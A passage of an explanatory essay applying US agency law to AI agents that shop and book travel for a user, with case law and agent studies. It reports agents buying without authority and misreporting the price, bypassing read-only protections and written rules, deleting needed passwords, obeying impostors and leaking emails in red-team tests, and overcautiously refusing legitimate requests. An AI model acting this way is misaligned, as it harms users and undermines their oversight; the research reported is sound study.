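A token can also be too narrow. If it covers only airlines and hotels, the agent cannot pay $60 for Dana's shuttle from the airport, although a human assistant might well have implied authority to book one, just as a driver has implied authority to buy gasoline. Software designers can widen the token, which gives a confused agent more to misuse. They can also have the agent ask about each extra purchase, but people who get too many requests start approving them without reading.

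### When permission ends

Sections 3.06 to 3.10 of the Restatement list the ways actual authority can end. The principal can revoke it, the agent can give it up, or it can end at a time they agreed on. It can also end when one of them dies or the principal loses legal capacity. It also ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer want the act done.

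An expiry date on a token works well when the end of the agent's authority is agreed in advance. Revocation is harder because different events end legal authority and disable the token. Under section 3.10, revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. If Dana texts her agent, "Stop, don't book anything," a human agent would lose authority on reading the message, but the token would still work. If she instead cancels the token in her account settings, the agent may have no notice until a request fails. A careful system would notify the agent and cancel the token whenever she did either one.

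A canceled token doesn't always stop working immediately either. A merchant can check a token's signature and expiry date without contacting the server that issued it, but that check won't show that Dana canceled the token five minutes ago. Either the merchant has to ask the server, or the server has to issue tokens that last only minutes. An AI agent can make many purchases in the time it takes a person to find the right settings page. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of comments to NIST, lists Okta, Cloudflare and others as supporting "machine-speed revocation".

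Even prompt revocation may not free Dana from a booking if the airline still reasonably believed that her agent had authority.

Changed circumstances are the hardest thing to account for in a token. Suppose a storm closes the resort on Wednesday, and the agent reads about it while comparing hotels. A human assistant should realize that Dana probably no longer wants the booking and ask her. But the token remains valid until Friday, and a room at the closed resort still meets its rules on price, dates and merchant type.

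In their July framework, Liu and colleagues recommend setting a maximum age for a user's consent, after which a service would refuse the request or ask the user again. This would catch an approval that Dana gave last month and forgot, but not one she gave ten minutes before the storm arrived.

### A chain of three agents

An AI agent may pass part of a job to another agent. Suppose Dana's agent asks a tour company's agent to find the hotel, and that agent asks a booking company's agent to pay for it.

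When a human agent does this, the law calls the person they appoint a subagent. Under section 3.15, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority. The subagent then acts for both the original principal and the appointing agent, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Dana could therefore hold her human assistant responsible for a mistake by someone the assistant had brought in. Her AI agent could pass on the job in the same way, but it has no money to compensate her.

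The software proposals concentrate on keeping permissions from growing along the chain. In the March draft, Liu and colleagues require the authorization server to check four things before it issues a token to the next agent:

- The current agent's token is valid and came from this server.
- The original permission allows delegation.
- The new permission is narrower than the original.
- The next agent has proved its identity.

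The server adds a signed entry to the new token for each handover. The July framework also requires a signature from the agent that passes on the job, so that neither the agent nor the server can extend the chain alone. The hotel checks every signature, and confirms that the chain leads back to Dana and that the payment is within every link's limits. If Dana's agent has $5,000 to spend, it might allow the tour company's agent to spend $2,500 on the hotel, and that agent might pass on permission for a single $2,400 payment.

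Narrowing each permission doesn't limit the total. Dana's agent could give one agent $3,000 for flights and a second agent $3,000 for a hotel. Each amount is below her $5,000 budget, but together they allow $6,000 of spending. To enforce the budget, either the server has to subtract each amount as the agent hands it out, or one payment service has to approve every charge.

Revocation also has to apply to the whole chain of tokens. If Dana cancels her agent's token after the booking company's agent has received one, that second agent could still use its token to pay for the hotel. To prevent this, the server would have to cancel every token derived from hers, and the hotel would have to check that the token was still valid before taking the money.

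The checks also can't preserve conditions that aren't in the token. If the tour company's agent drops the refund rule, the new permission is broader than the old one and the server should refuse it. But Dana's wish for a hotel that suits her children isn't in the token, so the server can't tell whether anyone passed it on. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* suggests that a receiving agent reply with its own structured version of the limits, for the user or the sending agent to approve. Dana's agent would then see that the tour company's version left out the children, if her agent had mentioned them.

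## Working out what the user means and when to ask

Dana's token can hold a budget, dates and a list of merchants, but hundreds of hotels might meet those limits. To choose one she would want, her agent has to work out what she meant. Human agents have to do this too, and agency law sets a standard for how they do it.

### How a human agent must read instructions

Section 2.02(2) of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook, gives two tests for whether an agent has interpreted an instruction reasonably. If the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning controls. Otherwise the agent must interpret the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to book somewhere at "the beach", which is what her family has always called one town. If the assistant knows this, he should book in that town. Otherwise he may reasonably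 look anywhere on the coast.

Context includes the agent's fiduciary duty (the duty to act loyally for the principal) and any circumstances the agent has notice of. Under section 2.02(3), the agent may likewise infer the principal's goals from what the principal has said and from the circumstances in which the job began.

Deborah DeMott, the Duke University law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, writes in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) that an agent must interpret instructions faithfully, according to what the agent reasonably understands the principal would wish when the agent decides how to act. The principal's present wishes therefore count for more than those the principal had when giving the instruction. The principal can also clarify an unclear request by sending new instructions along the way.

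DeMott calls an agent an extension of the principal and contrasts agents with fiduciaries who act as substitutes, using their own judgment of what is best for someone. A trustee managing a child's money may have to refuse what the child wants. Dana's assistant can tell her that the hotel she likes has terrible reviews, but it should book the hotel if she still wants it.

### The menagerie

DeMott develops this idea in an earlier chapter, *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (2014). The cases below loosely adapt her menagerie examples, with some facts added, and apply the Restatement's tests to an agent who buys animals for the menagerie's owner.

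Suppose an owner tells her agent to buy no more horses, and a week later one of her horses dies. If the agent knows she gave the order because the stable was full, a replacement might now serve her purpose, but if she gave it because horses cost too much, that reason still holds. Since her words still forbid the purchase and a call costs far less than a horse, an agent who thinks the order has lapsed should call her before buying.

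A menagerie owner gives her agent $100,000 to spend on animals as the agent sees fit, and the agent buys cobras. Her words cover cobras, but if the agent knows that she is terrified of snakes, the purchase is unauthorized. If the agent knows nothing about her views, whether the purchase is authorized depends on the context. A reasonable person might buy cobras for a menagerie with a reptile house and an experienced keeper, but not for one where children feed the animals by hand.

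An agent can also follow the words too literally. Suppose the owner asks for two zebras, and the agent buys two males because they are cheap, even though it knows she wants to breed them.

The opposite mistake is to override a user's preference out of good intentions. The owner has said she dislikes caged birds, but the agent buys a parrot because it expects visitors to love it and her to come around. Even if the agent is right about the visitors, the menagerie is hers, and the agent has replaced her judgment instead of carrying it out.

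### An order of steps for an AI agent

These cases suggest an order in which an AI agent could interpret Dana's request to book a beach week:

1. Read the words. "Book" asks for a purchase, while "find" would ask only for a search.
2. Look for a meaning the agent knows Dana gives those words. If she has said that a week always means Saturday to Saturday, the agent should use those days.
3. Consider what the trip is for. If she wants to take the children during their school holiday, a cheaper week in term time is no use.
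4. Check past dealings. If she has always chosen morning flights, the agent can choose one again unless she now says otherwise.
5. Check whether anything has changed, such as a storm closing the resort.
6. If two readings remain and would lead to different purchases, ask her.

The second step can override the first, because a meaning the agent knows takes priority over the ordinary meaning of the words. The fourth step requires a record of earlier trips, which a new assistant wouldn't have either. The fifth usually involves reading web pages, which the agent should treat as evidence and never as instructions.

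### Implied authority and value alignment

Developers can't write down every goal and limit in advance, so they try to train models to act in line with human values when the instructions don't cover a situation. AI researchers call this value alignment. Riedl and Desai compare it with implied authority, which fills gaps in a principal's instructions to a human agent.

In their example, someone tells an agent to send a document overnight, to arrive by 10 a.m., for up to $100. The agent may choose UPS at $95 over the Postal Service at $75, because the mail has been unreliable and $95 is within the limit. If the agent spent $150 without authority, it would owe the extra $50.

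In a later law article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, the same two researchers (Desai and Riedl, 2026) remove the price limit. In their example, a boss hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. that has to reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m., then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant chooses FedEx at $150, although UPS costs $100 and the Postal Service $75. Desai and Riedl conclude that the assistant probably had implied authority, given the urgency and the lack of direction.

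The comparison describes the shared problem well, but the two solutions differ. Implied authority depends on what a particular principal wants. Alignment training, as Riedl and Desai describe it, teaches a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and those criteria are the same for every user. A model could meet all three and still choose the $150 courier for someone on a tight budget. To choose well, it also needs facts about that person.

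Another of their examples shows that general values can even get in the way of doing what the user wants. A user wants a phonograph for under $500, and two sellers offer identical ones. The agent picks the more expensive one because its seller has committed to ending animal cruelty, a cause that fits the agent's training. The user never asked for this, so the agent has made the same mistake as the buyer of the parrot.

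In 2025, Riedl and Desai argued that alignment training makes models better at inferring the unstated parts of a request, so an agent with a harmless goal would be increasingly unlikely to carry out a plan that overtly harms the user. But they acknowledged that an agent might exceed its implied authority by accident, as with the $31.43 eggs.

### The $31 eggs

The columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that used its own web browser, only to find the lowest price for a dozen eggs with home delivery. Operator bought the eggs, as he recounts in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). OpenAI had released Operator as a preview in January 2025, according to its *Introducing Operator* (2025), and merged it into ChatGPT that July.

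Fowler gave Operator his address and logged in to grocery delivery services for it, without thinking about the credit cards saved in those accounts. Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a store with a $20 minimum order, and Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app notified him of a purchase.

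The eggs cost $13.19. Delivery, service, priority and bag fees added $15.24, and Operator added a $3 tip. It then reported the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout screen obscured some of the fees.

Fowler had asked Operator to find eggs, so it had no authority to buy them at any price. An agent following the first step in the list above would have caught this. The saved cards made the purchase possible, but logging in to a store for a search doesn't show a wish to buy. Riedl and Desai instead discuss the purchase as a problem of price, in which an agent has to weigh high prices during a bird flu outbreak against going without a staple food.

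OpenAI's rules required Operator to get confirmation before any purchase. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake, and that the company was examining why the agent occasionally didn't ask for confirmation.

### Whether AI agents notice what is missing

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when an instruction leaves something out or unclear. It used seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and the others left the goal, the background facts or the limits either ambiguous or missing. The study ran five models in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs, and judged every run against the complete instructions.

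| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Background facts missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent that wasn't given the goal usually failed to finish, which a user would notice. An agent that wasn't given the limits finished as often as one with complete instructions, but nearly always did something those instructions prohibited.

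That last result is less bad than it looks, because a human assistant can't follow a rule that nobody mentioned and the context doesn't suggest, and would often have actual authority to do what the rule prohibited. The ambiguous limits are a fairer test because the agent had some sign of a restriction. Agents broke them in more than half of those runs, though in some tasks the wording could have misled a careful person too.

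Agents given incomplete instructions seldom asked for information or permission. They did so in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. The same five models ran in all four, so the surrounding software accounts for much of the difference.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of an answer from runs with complete instructions. Answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the limits were missing. An agent without a goal gets stuck and so has a reason to ask, while one that doesn't know about a limit can finish without ever having such a reason.

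Research agents, which search for sources and write long reports, also tend to carry on without asking. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first studied how three junior researchers revised their questions after seeing an answer. In 176 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. The added information was most often the scope, such as a period or place (45%), followed by technical terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%).

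The team then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests and gave them to three research agents. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead. The answers met the original need less well, but their citations were no less accurate. A user could therefore get a carefully sourced report that answers the wrong question, with no sign of a problem.

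Stating an assumption didn't reliably help. In three of four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that didn't notice a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only the more serious gaps, which are also harder to fill by guessing. A stated assumption does let the reader of a report correct it and rerun the search, but it would be much less useful to Dana after her agent had bought a nonrefundable ticket.

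Developers can train agents to ask for clarification more often. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a training method that led an agent to ask for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test set. Across both vague and clear instructions, the agent judged correctly whether to ask 83.95% of the time, so about one decision in six was wrong.

More questions don't always produce better work, though. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports on Clariti, a model trained to ask about software problems before an agent starts on them. Clariti matched GPT-5's score of 36.8% while asking a simulated user an average of 3.0 questions to GPT-5's 5.1. It favors questions that are relevant to the task and that the user can answer. Dana can easily say which weekend she wants, but probably not which fare code to use. Some tests now penalize unnecessary questions as well as missing ones. One is HiL-Bench,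 which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) includes in its overview.

### Doing more than the user asked

Other experiments looked for agents that go too far on ordinary requests. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) stopped 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents partway. A different agent then took over the work, while another model played the user. Starting from real sessions made it harder for the agent to recognize the test.

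In one version, the user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Kimi K3 changed files anyway in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. One user asked Kimi why it had designed a program to hide a failure rather than stop. Kimi agreed that this was a problem and edited three files.

A model did the counting, and a person who checked ten of its verdicts disagreed with three. In all three, the agent had edited only comments or documents, which the person didn't count as a real change. If the ten cases are weighted to represent the full set, the person would have confirmed about 55% of the sessions the model flagged. The rates could be roughly half as high if only changes to working code count, although ten cases are too few for a precise figure. Editing a comment is still a small version of the eggs problem, since the user asked for information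 and the agent took an action.

In a second version, the agent needed to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. Agents bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. Some may have thought the protection was a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written rule against changing protected files. DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Terra no longer bypassed the protection in any session, but Kimi still broke the rule in 13. In one of those sessions, Kimi acknowledged the rule as a "hard constraint" and then reasoned that it needed to work around the rule.

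In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that writing limits down had a similar effect. In one of their 500 scenarios, an agent's task is to tidy a folder that contains some trash and the only copy of a company's production passwords. A careful agent would delete the trash and ask about the rest, but three of the four products they tested deleted the passwords.

In a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the instructions stated what the user had agreed to, but it overstepped in 17.1% when researchers removed only that statement. The researchers treat this as a flaw in earlier test designs, because an agent that can read the boundary in the prompt doesn't have to infer it. But agency law expects a human assistant to infer such boundaries without a written rule, for example that they should leave passwords alone.

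The choice of product also had a large effect. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The other three products, which are more permissive, overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another.

These results count against Riedl and Desai's optimism about accidents. The models had alignment training and the requests were harmless, but some agents still destroyed things the user needed. Training clearly helps in some cases, since two of the three models in Lim and Neo's test obeyed the written rule every time. Training was much less reliable at getting models to infer a limit that nobody had written down.

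### Approval by habit

Asking before every action may reduce an agent's overreach, but users can stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue" and describes it as a result of the coding agent's earlier default, which was to ask before running a command or changing a file.

Users approve 97% of Claude's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. However, the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends to do and why, so a user can compare it with what they wanted. A prompt about one command in the middle of a job is much harder to judge.

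Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful, though they didn't know what the study measured. The overall rate may not hold in other settings, but its fall over a session is good evidence that repeated prompts wear people down.

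Many users have stopped reading permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a separate classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Anthropic made it the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison itself, but small flaws in the study could not explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

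Those commands were dangerous for almost anyone, but a flight for the wrong weekend is an ordinary purchase that only Dana would recognize as a mistake. A classifier can compare the booking with what she wrote, but if her request was unclear, it has no better evidence of what she meant than the agent had. Only Dana can say which weekend she meant, so it makes sense to save her attention for questions like this.

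### When a question is worth asking

Suppose Dana's agent is about to buy $1,900 nonrefundable flights and estimates a 10% chance that it has misread her dates. Buying without asking has an expected loss of 10% of $1,900, or $190. If a text message takes two minutes of Dana's time and she values her time at $60 an hour, asking costs $2.

She might not notice the error even when asked. If she would catch it 90% of the time, the question saves $171 on average. More generally, asking is worthwhile when

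*chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake × chance that the user catches it > cost of asking*

At these prices, the question would be worth asking even if the chance of a mistake were only one in 800.

Now suppose the agent asks 40 questions about the trip, one about the dates and 39 about details such as seats and meals. Each of those 39 has a 2% chance of preventing a $20 mistake, so it is worth at most 40 cents, but it costs Dana $2 of her time. Suppose also that so many questions make her careless and she catches only half of the mistakes, which would be a smaller proportional drop than the one among Anthropic's testers.

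| | Ask about the dates only | Ask all forty questions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided on the flights | $171.00 | $95.00 |
| Expected loss avoided on small details | $0.00 | $7.80 |
| Cost of Dana's time | $2.00 | $80.00 |
| Net benefit | $169.00 | $22.80 |

Most of the benefit disappears because the burden of the 39 small questions far outweighs what they save, and they also make the important question less effective. The agent would do better to use past trips to settle the small details and ask about the dates in a message that also shows the price and refund terms.

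A mistake matters less if Dana can undo it. Her $2,400 hotel costs more than the flights, but she can cancel it. If canceling would take $10 worth of her time, a 10% chance of a mistake has an expected cost of only $1, so the agent can reasonably book the hotel and tell her afterward. Waiting to ask can also do harm. The assistant whose boss is on the phone could miss the last courier pickup.

Researchers can test how sensitive agents are to the burden of asking questions. *LHAW* (2026) gives agents a tool for questioning the user, varies how burdensome they believe a question to be, and measures how much each question improves the result.

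The 10% is the weak point in the calculation. An agent has to notice that an instruction has two readings before it can estimate the chance of choosing the wrong one, and Wen and colleagues found that research agents usually don't notice. If Dana's agent had been certain it had the right weekend, its estimate would have been close to zero and the formula would have favored buying.

Dana's instruction avoids this problem. She told the agent to buy nothing nonrefundable without asking, so it had to ask about the flights however sure it was. It would also have to ask about a $15 nonrefundable shuttle ticket with a 1% chance of being a mistake, even though the expected loss is 15 cents and asking costs $2. Dana may have reasons that the calculation leaves out, such as waiting for her employer to approve the time off. A human agent who skipped the question because buying had the lower expected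 cost would be overriding a known preference.

The condition is also easier for software to apply than the formula, because it depends on the refund terms, which the airline publishes, and doesn't require the agent to judge its own uncertainty. Dana's rule would have produced only one question on the whole trip, about the flights, because the hotel was refundable.

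## Relying on someone who claims to speak for the user

Suppose Dana's agent buys the $1,900 nonrefundable flights without asking, and she demands her money back because she never allowed the purchase. The airline knew nothing about her refund rule and received only an order from software using her account. Whether the airline can hold her to the purchase depends on apparent authority.

### A belief that starts with the principal

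Under sections 2.03 and 3.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, the airline's belief that the agent had authority must be reasonable and traceable to Dana's own words or conduct.

Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) illustrates both requirements with a gas station. Richard, the owner, has told his employee Paul not to sell car care products, but he tells a customer, Jess, that Paul can help her with anything she needs. If Paul then sells her two air fresheners, the sale probably binds Richard, because Jess heard his remark and didn't know about his private instruction. If Paul sells her the station, the sale probably doesn't bind Richard, because she couldn't reasonably think an attendant had that power.

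Suppose a man who has never worked at the station buys its uniform online, wears it there and sells a customer some air fresheners. The customer reasonably believes the man works there, but Richard did nothing to cause that belief, so the sale doesn't bind Richard.

Any software can announce "I am acting for Dana," so the announcement is no evidence of anything Dana did.

A formal declaration of authority adds nothing if it comes from the person claiming that authority. In the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Gayles v. Sky Zone Trampoline Park* (2021), Joan Tongol took her son's friends to a trampoline park for his birthday. On a computer there, she ticked a box certifying that she was the parent or guardian of every child on her list, or held a power of attorney for them. The form also waived the right to sue in court. One boy broke his leg, and his mother sued.

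The park argued that Tongol had apparent authority to sign for the mother, who had left her son with Tongol and knew where they were going. The court disagreed and refused to send the case to arbitration. The mother had never communicated with the park, directly or indirectly, so the park's belief that Tongol could sign for her was based only on what Tongol had told it.

### When the third party has to ask

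The court also found the park's reliance unreasonable. Tongol had listed ten children with eight different surnames, and no employee asked her about it. The park complained that checking such claims would be an impossible burden. The court replied that the park could put a form on its website for parents to sign.

Under the New York State Bar Association's *Jury Instructions* (2016), anyone who deals with an agent must make reasonable efforts to find out how far the agent's authority goes. Riedl and Desai, by contrast, argue that the principal is responsible for managing apparent authority, and that the third party doesn't have to verify it because agents give an implied warranty that they have authority.

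The two views lead to the same result for an ordinary purchase but differ when something looks odd. In that case, an AI agent's warranty that it has authority is a poor reason not to check. A human agent who wrongly claims authority can be made to pay damages, but the software has no money to pay them.

Unusual terms call for more care than routine ones. In a case before the Ninth Circuit (2025), a US federal appeals court, a pilot had signed an airport service company's landing card, which limited the company's liability. Testimony suggested that no other such company's card did so. The court held that even if pilots can generally sign landing cards for aircraft owners, there was a factual dispute over whether that authority covered this clause.

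By the same reasoning, an airline could assume that Dana's agent may accept its baggage rules. If the airline also wants permission to sell her travel history, it should ask her directly.

### After the user says stop

Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. Under section 3.11, it ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority.

Suppose Dana tells a hotel chain in March that her AI agent will handle her bookings. In June she tells the agent to stop, but a software fault makes it book a room in July. The chain can probably hold her to the booking, because nobody told it that she had withdrawn the agent's authority.

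Canceling the agent's token might not be enough to protect Dana. If the chain could have checked the token in a fraction of a second but didn't, Dana could argue that the chain's belief in the agent's authority was unreasonable. The chain could answer that other hotels don't check either. A Restatement comment that the court quotes in *Gayles* supports considering industry practice, so this defense would weaken as more merchants adopted live checks.

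### Estoppel and undisclosed principals

Section 2.05 covers, as estoppel, cases where a person has made no manifestation but has let a false belief continue. Suppose a former roommate's AI agent keeps booking hotel rooms in Dana's name. The hotel emails her the confirmations, which she reads and ignores. She never presented the agent as hers, so it has no apparent authority. But she knew what the hotel believed and took no reasonable steps to correct it.

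Dana would be liable if the hotel was justifiably led to act to its own detriment, for example by turning other guests away. She could also be liable if she had carelessly caused the hotel's belief. The Restatement's definition of apparent authority doesn't require such a loss.

Section 2.06 covers an undisclosed principal, whose existence the third party doesn't know about. Desai and Riedl explain that the third party treats the agent as the other side of the contract and can judge only the agent's ability to perform. Dana would be an undisclosed principal if her agent's provider bought the tickets in its own name. The airline couldn't rely on any manifestation from her, because it wouldn't know she existed. Even so, section 2.06(2) would prevent her from relying on a private limit on authority against the airline if the airline would reasonably have assumed wider authority had it known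 about her.

AI agents often create the opposite situation, in which the third party knows about the principal but not the agent. When an agent logs in as Dana, the airline thinks she is at the keyboard. The airline has no belief about an agent's authority, so the definition in section 2.03 fits awkwardly. A court might reach the same result through estoppel if Dana's carelessness caused the mistake.

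### What the airline can point to

As of April 2026, US courts had not directly addressed how agency doctrine applies to AI agents, according to *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, an article by the law firm Venable. Venable says the access and permissions that a company gives an AI system may bear on whether the system has authority but don't settle it. The airline would therefore have to argue from older cases, using whatever it knew about Dana when it took the order.

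| What the airline knows | Why it may count as Dana's manifestation | Why it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Her account is logged in | She opened the account with the airline herself | A thief with her password looks the same |
| Her card is stored there | She left it there to pay for purchases | She may have saved it only for purchases she makes herself |
| Her wallet is linked to the agent | She approved a connection that lets the agent pay | The approval may not cover this kind of purchase |
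| The agent has booked for her before | She paid for those trips without objecting | They may have been cheaper or refundable |

The airline's best argument for relying on credentials alone is that Dana controlled the risk. She chose the agent, gave it access and could have set a spending limit, while the airline couldn't see her conversation with it. If merchants were bound by private instructions, any customer who regretted a purchase could claim to have told the agent not to make it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* describes agency law as protecting third parties from having to work out who is ultimately responsible.

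Dana could reply that she gave her password to the agent and said nothing to the airline. The mother in *Gayles* had entrusted Tongol with her son, and that still wasn't a manifestation to the park. A password also works the same whether its owner shared it or a thief stole it, so if having the password were enough to create apparent authority, the thief would have that authority too.

Dana has the better argument if the airline relied only on her password. Her case is weaker if she dealt with the airline directly, for instance by clicking "Allow" on its own page to let the agent "manage bookings". If the agent then cancels her flight, it acts without actual authority, but her click was a manifestation to the airline, so the airline has good reason to treat the cancellation as hers.

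Earlier purchases help only if they show that Dana let the agent act. In a 2002 case on the New York State Bar Association's list, a bank's deputy chairperson had apparent authority to sign trade confirmations. The bank's officers had done so six times before, and the bank had accepted the payments.

A later trampoline park case, *Checchio v. Evermore*, shows the limit of relying on earlier waivers. A mother had signed five waivers for her daughter in 2016, and in 2018 a friend named Valenti took the girl to the park and signed another. Two weeks before the decision in *Gayles*, the trial judge at first found that Valenti had authority because the mother knew from experience that Valenti would have to sign a waiver. The New Jersey Appellate Division concluded that the 2016 agreements, which also had different wording, gave Valenti no authority to sign the 2018 one.

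The airline would therefore have little reason to rely on Dana's agent if she had booked five earlier trips herself, and much more if the agent had booked them and she had paid.

If Dana had connected the agent to her airline account, the airline could probably hold her to the $1,900 flights. Nonrefundable fares are common, the price was ordinary, and nothing in the order suggested that she had a rule against them or wanted a different weekend. She would have a much better case if the order had come with a signed record of her rule.

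### A company's own chatbot

Companies also use software to speak to their customers, which puts the company in Dana's position. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, the passenger, Moffatt, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that they could not.

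Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused it, but admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The tribunal decided the case on negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website". The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

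The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The tribunal based its decision on negligence. It didn't find that the chatbot was Air Canada's agent in law, or that its answer formed a contract. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could defend itself against a negligence claim, but not against one based on apparent authority, which depends on what the customer reasonably believed. Moffatt might well have succeeded on that ground too, because Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own site to answer such questions and the answer was plausible, unlike a promise of free flights for life.

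The decision is also limited as a precedent because it comes from a small claims tribunal, and Air Canada neither explained its argument about the chatbot nor supplied the contract terms it relied on. In April 2026, Venable cited *Moffatt* as its example of a company held liable for a chatbot's statement, and reported that US courts had not yet ruled definitively on whether a company is responsible for an AI agent that exceeds its set limits.

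### When someone tells the AI agent that Dana agreed

Suppose Dana's sister texts the AI agent, "Dana's happy to switch to the hotel on the harbor. It's $600 more and nonrefundable." Like the airline before it, the agent must now decide whether to rely on someone else's account of what Dana wants.

A human assistant would have to trace the claim to Dana in the same way, because actual authority also depends on the principal's manifestations. Dana can let other people give instructions, since section 8.09(2) requires an agent to obey lawful instructions from "persons designated by the principal". Her sister's text is enough if Dana has told the agent that her sister may choose the hotel, but otherwise the agent has only her sister's word that she speaks for Dana.

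AI agents are often bad at distinguishing people who speak for the user from people who only claim to. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and had email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. They carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, unless the request looked obviously harmful. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and got an agent to give him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it.

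A researcher also changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the existing channel, the agent noticed that the underlying user ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its own memory files and gave the impostor administrative access. The study was designed to find failures, so it can't show how common they are.

*SEA* (He, Han et al., 2026) measures how often impostors succeed, using 320 simulated scams in Chinese and English. The attacker posed as someone the user trusted and might start by requesting $50 for parking, then work up to a $3,000 surgery deposit. On the Chinese tasks, attackers obtained money or sensitive information in 16.9% of conversations with GPT-6 and 84.3% of those with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

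Every model checked less than a third of the claims it could have, and those that checked more weren't always safer. DeepSeek-v4 checked the most, at 31.6%, but attackers succeeded against it 75% of the time. GPT-5.4 checked 9.5%, and attackers succeeded against it only 18.1% of the time. Checking was unreliable partly because, in a quarter of the tasks, accomplices controlled the channels an agent would use to check and confirmed the attacker's story.

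*Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, let attackers send forged photos, documents and websites. The forgeries made agents check more claims (65.1%, up from 54.7%), but attacks also succeeded more often (29.2%, up from 19.9%). Across seven newer models, attack success rates ranged from 7.1% to 34.5%. Claude Opus 5 resisted attacks best but wrongly refused 32.1% of legitimate requests. An agent that cautious might turn Dana's sister away even when Dana had put her in charge of the hotel.

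When several people share an agent, it is harder to keep track of who may ask for what. *μ-Bench* (2026) tested shared voice agents. In 22% to 72% of the episodes that involved tools, an agent made at least one call that conflicted with what the speaker wanted or was allowed to do. The tools accepted whatever name the agent gave for the requester, without checking the voice. Episodes with such a call still met the test's standard for success 39% to 62% of the time, so a correct result doesn't show that the right person asked for it.

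### Approvals that arrive secondhand

Other AI agents can also pass on an approval. In an example from *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent may be entitled to relay the message that someone approved a $100 expense claim without being entitled to approve the claim itself.

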